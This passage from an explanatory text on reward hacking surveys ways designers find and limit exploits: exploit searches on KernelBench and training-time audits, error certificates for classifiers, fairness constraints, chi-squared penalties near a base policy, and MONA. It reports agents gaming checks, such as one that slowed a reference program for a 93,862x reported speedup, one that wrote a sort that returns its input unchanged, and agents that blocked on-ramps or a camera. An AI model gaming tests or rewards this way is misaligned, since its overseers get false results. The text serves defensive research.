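All the KernelBench tasks in this experiment use the same checks, so a patch discovered on one task protects the others. Terminal Bench tasks have their own checks and share less code, which probably explains why the patches helped less there. The bottom two rows show that testing with an attacker that has no hints can overstate how well a block holds. Known exploits still worked in 39% of attempts, more than twice the success rate of the attacker that had to find its own.

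On KernelBench, the fixer also blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, and no one noticed at the time. To save time, the researchers had used one reference solution as the solver, and it didn't exercise all the code that other honest solutions might use.

When a search finds no exploit, the strength of that evidence depends partly on what the searcher could see. In one KernelBench task, an agent has to speed up a program, and its score is the reference program's running time divided by its own. A hacker that could read the checks slowed the reference program by making it do useless work, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers with access to the checks used this trick twice, but none of 49 attempts without access found it.

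If n independent attempts all fail to find an exploit, the designer can be 95% confident that the chance per attempt is below about 3/n. For 49 attempts, that is about 6%. To rule out an exploit that turns up once in a million attempts, which a long training run might well find, the designer would need about three million attempts with no exploit found. The calculation assumes that later attempts resemble the ones in the test. An agent with more skill, or with access to the checks, may be much more likely to find an exploit.

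Short attempts can also miss exploits. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of games with memory of the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover a hack, and once they had used it, they almost always hacked again. A test that cleared their memory after each game could miss most of the cheating. Longer searches can also reveal more, as in the hundred-round runs of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*.

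The search therefore has to continue during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains organizations of AI agents, audited its environments in advance but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, and others closed leaks. In Xiaomi's MiMo coding environment, for instance, *Avalon-M1* found reference solutions on a separate branch of the version history, where an agent could read them. It may not have used the version that Xiaomi's hack agent had found clean.

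### An upper bound on the error

For a classifier, an auditor can go further and calculate an upper bound on the error. Alavi's *audited certificate* does this for inputs with edited shortcuts, such as bird photographs with new backgrounds. A valid edit doesn't change the right answer. The classifier can therefore be wrong on the edited image only if it was wrong on the original or if the edit changed its prediction, so the error is at most the sum of those two rates. The certificate adds allowances for chance and for faulty edits:

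error ≤ e + s₁ + (c + s₂) / (1 − d).

- **e** is the measured error on ordinary inputs.
- **c** is the share of accepted edits that change the prediction.
- **d** is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that are false accepts, estimated by auditing a sample.
- **s₁** and **s₂** allow for sampling error in e and c.

Dividing by 1 − d covers the worst case, in which false accepts never change the prediction. All the observed changes then come from the valid edits, which may be only 1 − d of all the edits. If there are several types of edit, the auditor calculates the last term for each type and uses the largest value.

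Each sampling allowance is √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), where n is the sample size and β is the accepted risk that the allowance is too small. At 95% confidence, the total risk is 5%, which the certificate splits equally among e, c and d. It then divides the shares for c and d among the types of edit. With two types, β is 1/60 for e and 1/120 for each c.

Suppose the base error is 2%, each type of edit changes 3% of predictions, each estimate uses 10,000 samples, and the audit limit d is 5.8%. Then s₁ is 1.43 percentage points and s₂ is 1.55, so the bound in percent is

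2 + 1.43 + (3 + 1.55) / 0.942 = 8.3.

An audit limit of 5.8% requires about 80 edits of each type with no bad ones. Fifty clean edits would be enough for one estimate at 95% confidence, but at the stricter confidence level the certificate requires, they give a limit of 9.1%, which raises the bound to 8.4%. A larger sample helps more, lowering the bound to 6.2% with 100,000 samples for each estimate and the original audit limit.

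The certificate gives a conservative upper bound on the error, so the actual error may be much lower. In Alavi's experiment with birds, backgrounds and watermarks, the bounds were 7.8% to 8.9% for the fully retrained networks, whose measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%.

The bound covers any mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs with one edit, but not inputs with combinations of edits. In one of Alavi's simulations, the base error was 8.5%, and two edits separately changed 24.0% and 19.5% of predictions. These three figures add up to 52%, but the model was wrong every time both edits were applied. The auditor would have to include that combination as its own type of edit. Similarly, an edit that picks a background at random often leaves the type of background unchanged, so the auditor needs a separate edit that always reverses the type to cover cases where the background always misleads.

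The samples must also be ones that nobody used to train the model or choose the edits. And the checker must not accept valid edits more often when they leave the model's prediction unchanged. When a simulated checker rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the model's prediction, the true error exceeded the bound in 98% of audits with 200 edits of each type.

The certificate can't cover a shortcut that none of the edits change, and ordinary data alone can't fill this gap. Suppose a bird's shape and its background both predict the label. The same data would fit whether shape is the core feature and background is the shortcut, or the reverse. On images where shape and background predict different labels, any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so a classifier's accuracies on those images in the two cases add up to 100%. The auditor has to know which feature is the shortcut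 before any test can show whether the classifier has stopped using it.

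## Limiting the effect instead of the channel

A designer can't block or test proxies that nobody has thought of, but can leave the channels open and limit what the optimizer achieves through them. For example, a lender can require equal approval rates for every racial group, whatever inputs its model uses. Designers can also correct the weights on the proxies, keep a system close to ordinary behavior, or stop rewarding it for distant consequences. These methods don't require a full list of channels, but each requires the designer to measure something else.

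### Requiring equal outcomes

A model satisfies *demographic parity* if it approves the same share of each group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that the most accurate way to reach a given level of parity is to rank the people in each group by their predicted probability of success and set a separate cutoff for each group. Because separate cutoffs may be illegal, many methods use group labels during training, often to penalize differences in approval rates, but not as an input to the finished model.

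Such a model can imitate separate cutoffs only by inferring each person's group from the other inputs, so the constraint rewards it for using proxies. A flexible enough model can reproduce separate cutoffs if the proxies reveal the group exactly, but if they reveal it only partly, the model favors people whose other inputs resemble those of the disadvantaged group.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated hiring data. Men average 11 years of experience and women 5, women tend to have longer hair, and past hiring depended only on experience. A parity method nearly equalized the hiring rates by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

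They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program and simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other inputs revealed little about gender (AUC 0.59). With ordinary training, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The parity method raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. Of the 43 applicants whom only the parity method rejected, 5 were women.

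Neural networks can infer the group much more accurately. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict attributes such as "smiling" or "attractive" from photographs of celebrities, with a penalty for unequal rates between groups. They tested 72 pairs of predicted and protected attributes, each at 12 penalty strengths. They then trained a linear classifier to recover the protected attribute from each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the classifier tended to become more accurate as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the networks predicted "attractive", the classifier's accuracy at recovering gender rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

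An outcome constraint can therefore have the opposite effect from concept erasure. Lohaus and colleagues did not expect their findings to apply to erasure methods.

To see how the networks used gender, the researchers built one that used it explicitly. It had one output for attractiveness and another for gender, and it made decisions from a weighted sum of the two. Its decisions matched those of a penalized network about as well as two training runs of the same penalized network, begun from different random starts, matched each other. The researchers then replaced each person's gender output with a typical value for the other gender. For the networks closest to parity, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. When the networks predicted "smiling", parity required only a small correction, and few decisions changed.

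### The dispute over hidden cutoffs

A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination, bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race or sex, even to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that their penalized networks do much the same thing with inferred gender, and that such methods are likely to be unlawful in many US settings. They want legislators to change the law so that organizations can use these methods.

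Legal opinion is divided. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that building nondiscrimination into an algorithm's design is legally safer than adjusting scores afterward. The legal scholar Jason Bent argued that combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues take a middle position, that the answer depends on how a particular system behaves. A company might have a defense if its training labels were biased, because two people with the same predicted score might then not be equally qualified.

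The ethical argument for separate cutoffs is that they are easier to understand and keep the most qualified people in each group ahead of the rest. A designer can also set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. Hidden adjustments guarantee none of this, and Lipton and colleagues warn that such adjustments encourage developers to add inputs that reveal group membership but are irrelevant to qualifications. They also acknowledge that separate cutoffs can themselves be a form of discrimination. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) object more generally that enforcing parity without asking why groups differ may cause long-term harm.

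Where the law allows both, separate cutoffs seem better than a model that guesses which group people belong to. An outcome constraint of either kind suits cases where the outcome matters most and there are too many proxies to list, as in Meta's delivery of housing ads. But the designer has to know or estimate each person's group and measure the whole outcome, because a lender with equal approval rates could still charge one group higher interest.

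### Keeping the variable in training

A designer who objects only to the extra weight that proxies gain when a model loses an input can use a more limited correction. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose one for models that set prices or determine eligibility. The designer trains the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other variables don't absorb its weight, and then averages the attribute out when making predictions.

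The lender in the earlier example predicts repayment from a protected attribute A and a neighborhood measure Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. The full model is 0.4A + 0.2Z. To average out A, the lender replaces each applicant's value of A with the population mean of 0, which leaves 0.2Z.

| Method | Prediction | Covariance with A | Variance in repayment explained |
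|---|---|---|---|
| Use both variables | 0.4A + 0.2Z | 0.50 | 28% |
| Drop A before training | 0.4Z | 0.20 | 16% |
| Train with A, then average it out | 0.2Z | 0.10 | 12% |
| Drop both | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Averaging removes the rerouting and leaves only the residual effect. It loses some accuracy compared with dropping A, but much less than dropping both variables would. Pope and Sydnor likewise say that their method maintains accuracy relative to banning the contentious variables outright. In a nonlinear model, the lender would calculate each applicant's prediction once for every group and average the results, weighted by each group's share of the population.

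This method treats pure proxies differently than a parity constraint does. In the hiring simulation, it would give hair length no weight, because hair length predicts nothing once the model includes experience and gender. It also wouldn't equalize hiring, because men would still have more experience. The method can even widen a gap. For example, if the full model is 0.2A − 0.6Z, averaging out A changes the prediction's covariance with A from −0.10 to −0.30, a larger change than dropping A causes. The method therefore suits a lender that accepts Z's own contribution to the prediction and wants to remove only what Z contributes as a proxy for A.

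This method fails if the lender can't measure A accurately in the training data. Suppose the lender's estimate of A has a correlation of 0.8 with the true value and its errors are unrelated to everything else. The weight on Z is then 0.29 instead of 0.20, which restores 43% of the increase the lender was trying to prevent. The lender also has to include other important causes of repayment, or Z will absorb their weight too.

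### Staying close to ordinary behavior

Agents can exploit a proxy by changing the conditions that made it reliable. In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars helped regulate traffic among human drivers, and the true goal was to minimize total commuting time. Average speed was a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But a program trained to maximize average speed used its cars to block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

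Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a definition of reward hacking on cases like this. The designer chooses a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

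They prove a lower bound on how the true reward changes. Let P be the increase in average proxy reward over the base policy and T the increase in average true reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

T ≥ [P − √((1 − r²)D)] / r,

where D is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies. To calculate it, take each combination of state and action, divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the base policy does, and subtract 1. D is the average of the results over the new policy's visits. It is zero when the two policies visit everything equally often.

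The bound follows from splitting the proxy, measured in standard deviations, into r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change of policy can't raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √D, so the remainder can account for at most √((1 − r²)D) of the increase in the proxy, and the rest must come from the true reward.

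If r is 0.8, D is 1 and the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If D is 4 and the proxy rises by 1, the true reward could fall by up to 0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the system to maximize the proxy minus a penalty on √D. The penalty discourages blocking the on-ramps, even if nobody foresaw that strategy, because ordinary drivers almost never block them.

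Developers already use a similar penalty when they train chatbots on a model of human ratings. It limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that the new and original models assign to each response. Laidlaw and colleagues make two changes to this penalty, one of which is to compare the states that the policies reach as well as the actions they choose, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing states as well as actions is equivalent to comparing actions alone.

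They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare behavior much more. Suppose the base policy does something once in a million steps and the new policy does it in 1% of steps, or 10,000 times as often. KL uses the logarithm of this ratio, so the behavior adds only about 0.01 × ln(10,000) = 0.09 to the divergence. Chi-squared uses the ratio itself, so the behavior adds about 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

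The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
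| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. The chi-squared penalty prevented it in every task but limited improvement much more in some tasks than in others. In traffic and glucose control, the policy trained with this penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, probably because a much better policy would have to behave very differently from the base policy.

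These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward for each method, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. The theory suggests a strength of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, which requires estimating r from a sample of ordinary behavior where someone has measured the true reward. The strength may not need to be exact, since the chi-squared penalty on states tended to work over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

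The base policy also has to be acceptable. If a recommender's base policy already provokes anger, staying close to it preserves the problem. Farquhar and colleagues add that distance from familiar behavior doesn't measure how dangerous or hard to supervise an action is. The method is most useful when a safe way of doing the task already exists and the designer wants a moderate improvement on it.

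### Rewarding only the near future

MONA trains an agent on each step's immediate reward combined with an overseer's advance judgment of the step. It doesn't require a safe base policy, but a MONA agent usually gets less reward than an ordinary one because training ignores later rewards.

How much this matters depends on where the lost reward came from. In the loan experiment, the model earned 1 point for a decision that matched the biased data and lost 1 point for any other. Cash flow predicts the rewarded decision 70% of the time, so a model that doesn't use nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model earned about that much, so it lost only reward that the designer didn't want it to earn.

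The reward that MONA gave up in the programming task came from bad work. When asked for a sorting program after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. In other tasks, MONA could give up good strategies like AlphaGo's move 37.

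A designer can recover some performance by rewarding the agent over several steps instead of one. Farquhar and colleagues found that in the Camera Dropbox grid world, an agent given less accurate approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at long enough horizons it learned to block the camera. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps. The safe limit therefore depends on the length of the shortest exploit, which a designer usually won't know.

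Good approval can keep the loss in performance small. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It may do better, because it can choose a better action at each step than the expert would. If approval reflects the best possible continuation, the agent's policy is optimal.

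Real overseers are less accurate, and there is little evidence yet on how well MONA works with approval from a learned model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behavior in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval. These figures come from the original researchers' released data, so they are not an independent replication. The paper's own experiments replaced perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to recognize intended behavior and hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so longer training could improve its performance or bring the hacking back.

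To use MONA, a designer must be able to judge how useful a step is before seeing its results. Getting that judgment from a better forecaster can reopen the channel. If the overseer of the loan model used a prediction market, traders might notice that a summary secretly conveyed nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

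In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring before using MONA, except where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.
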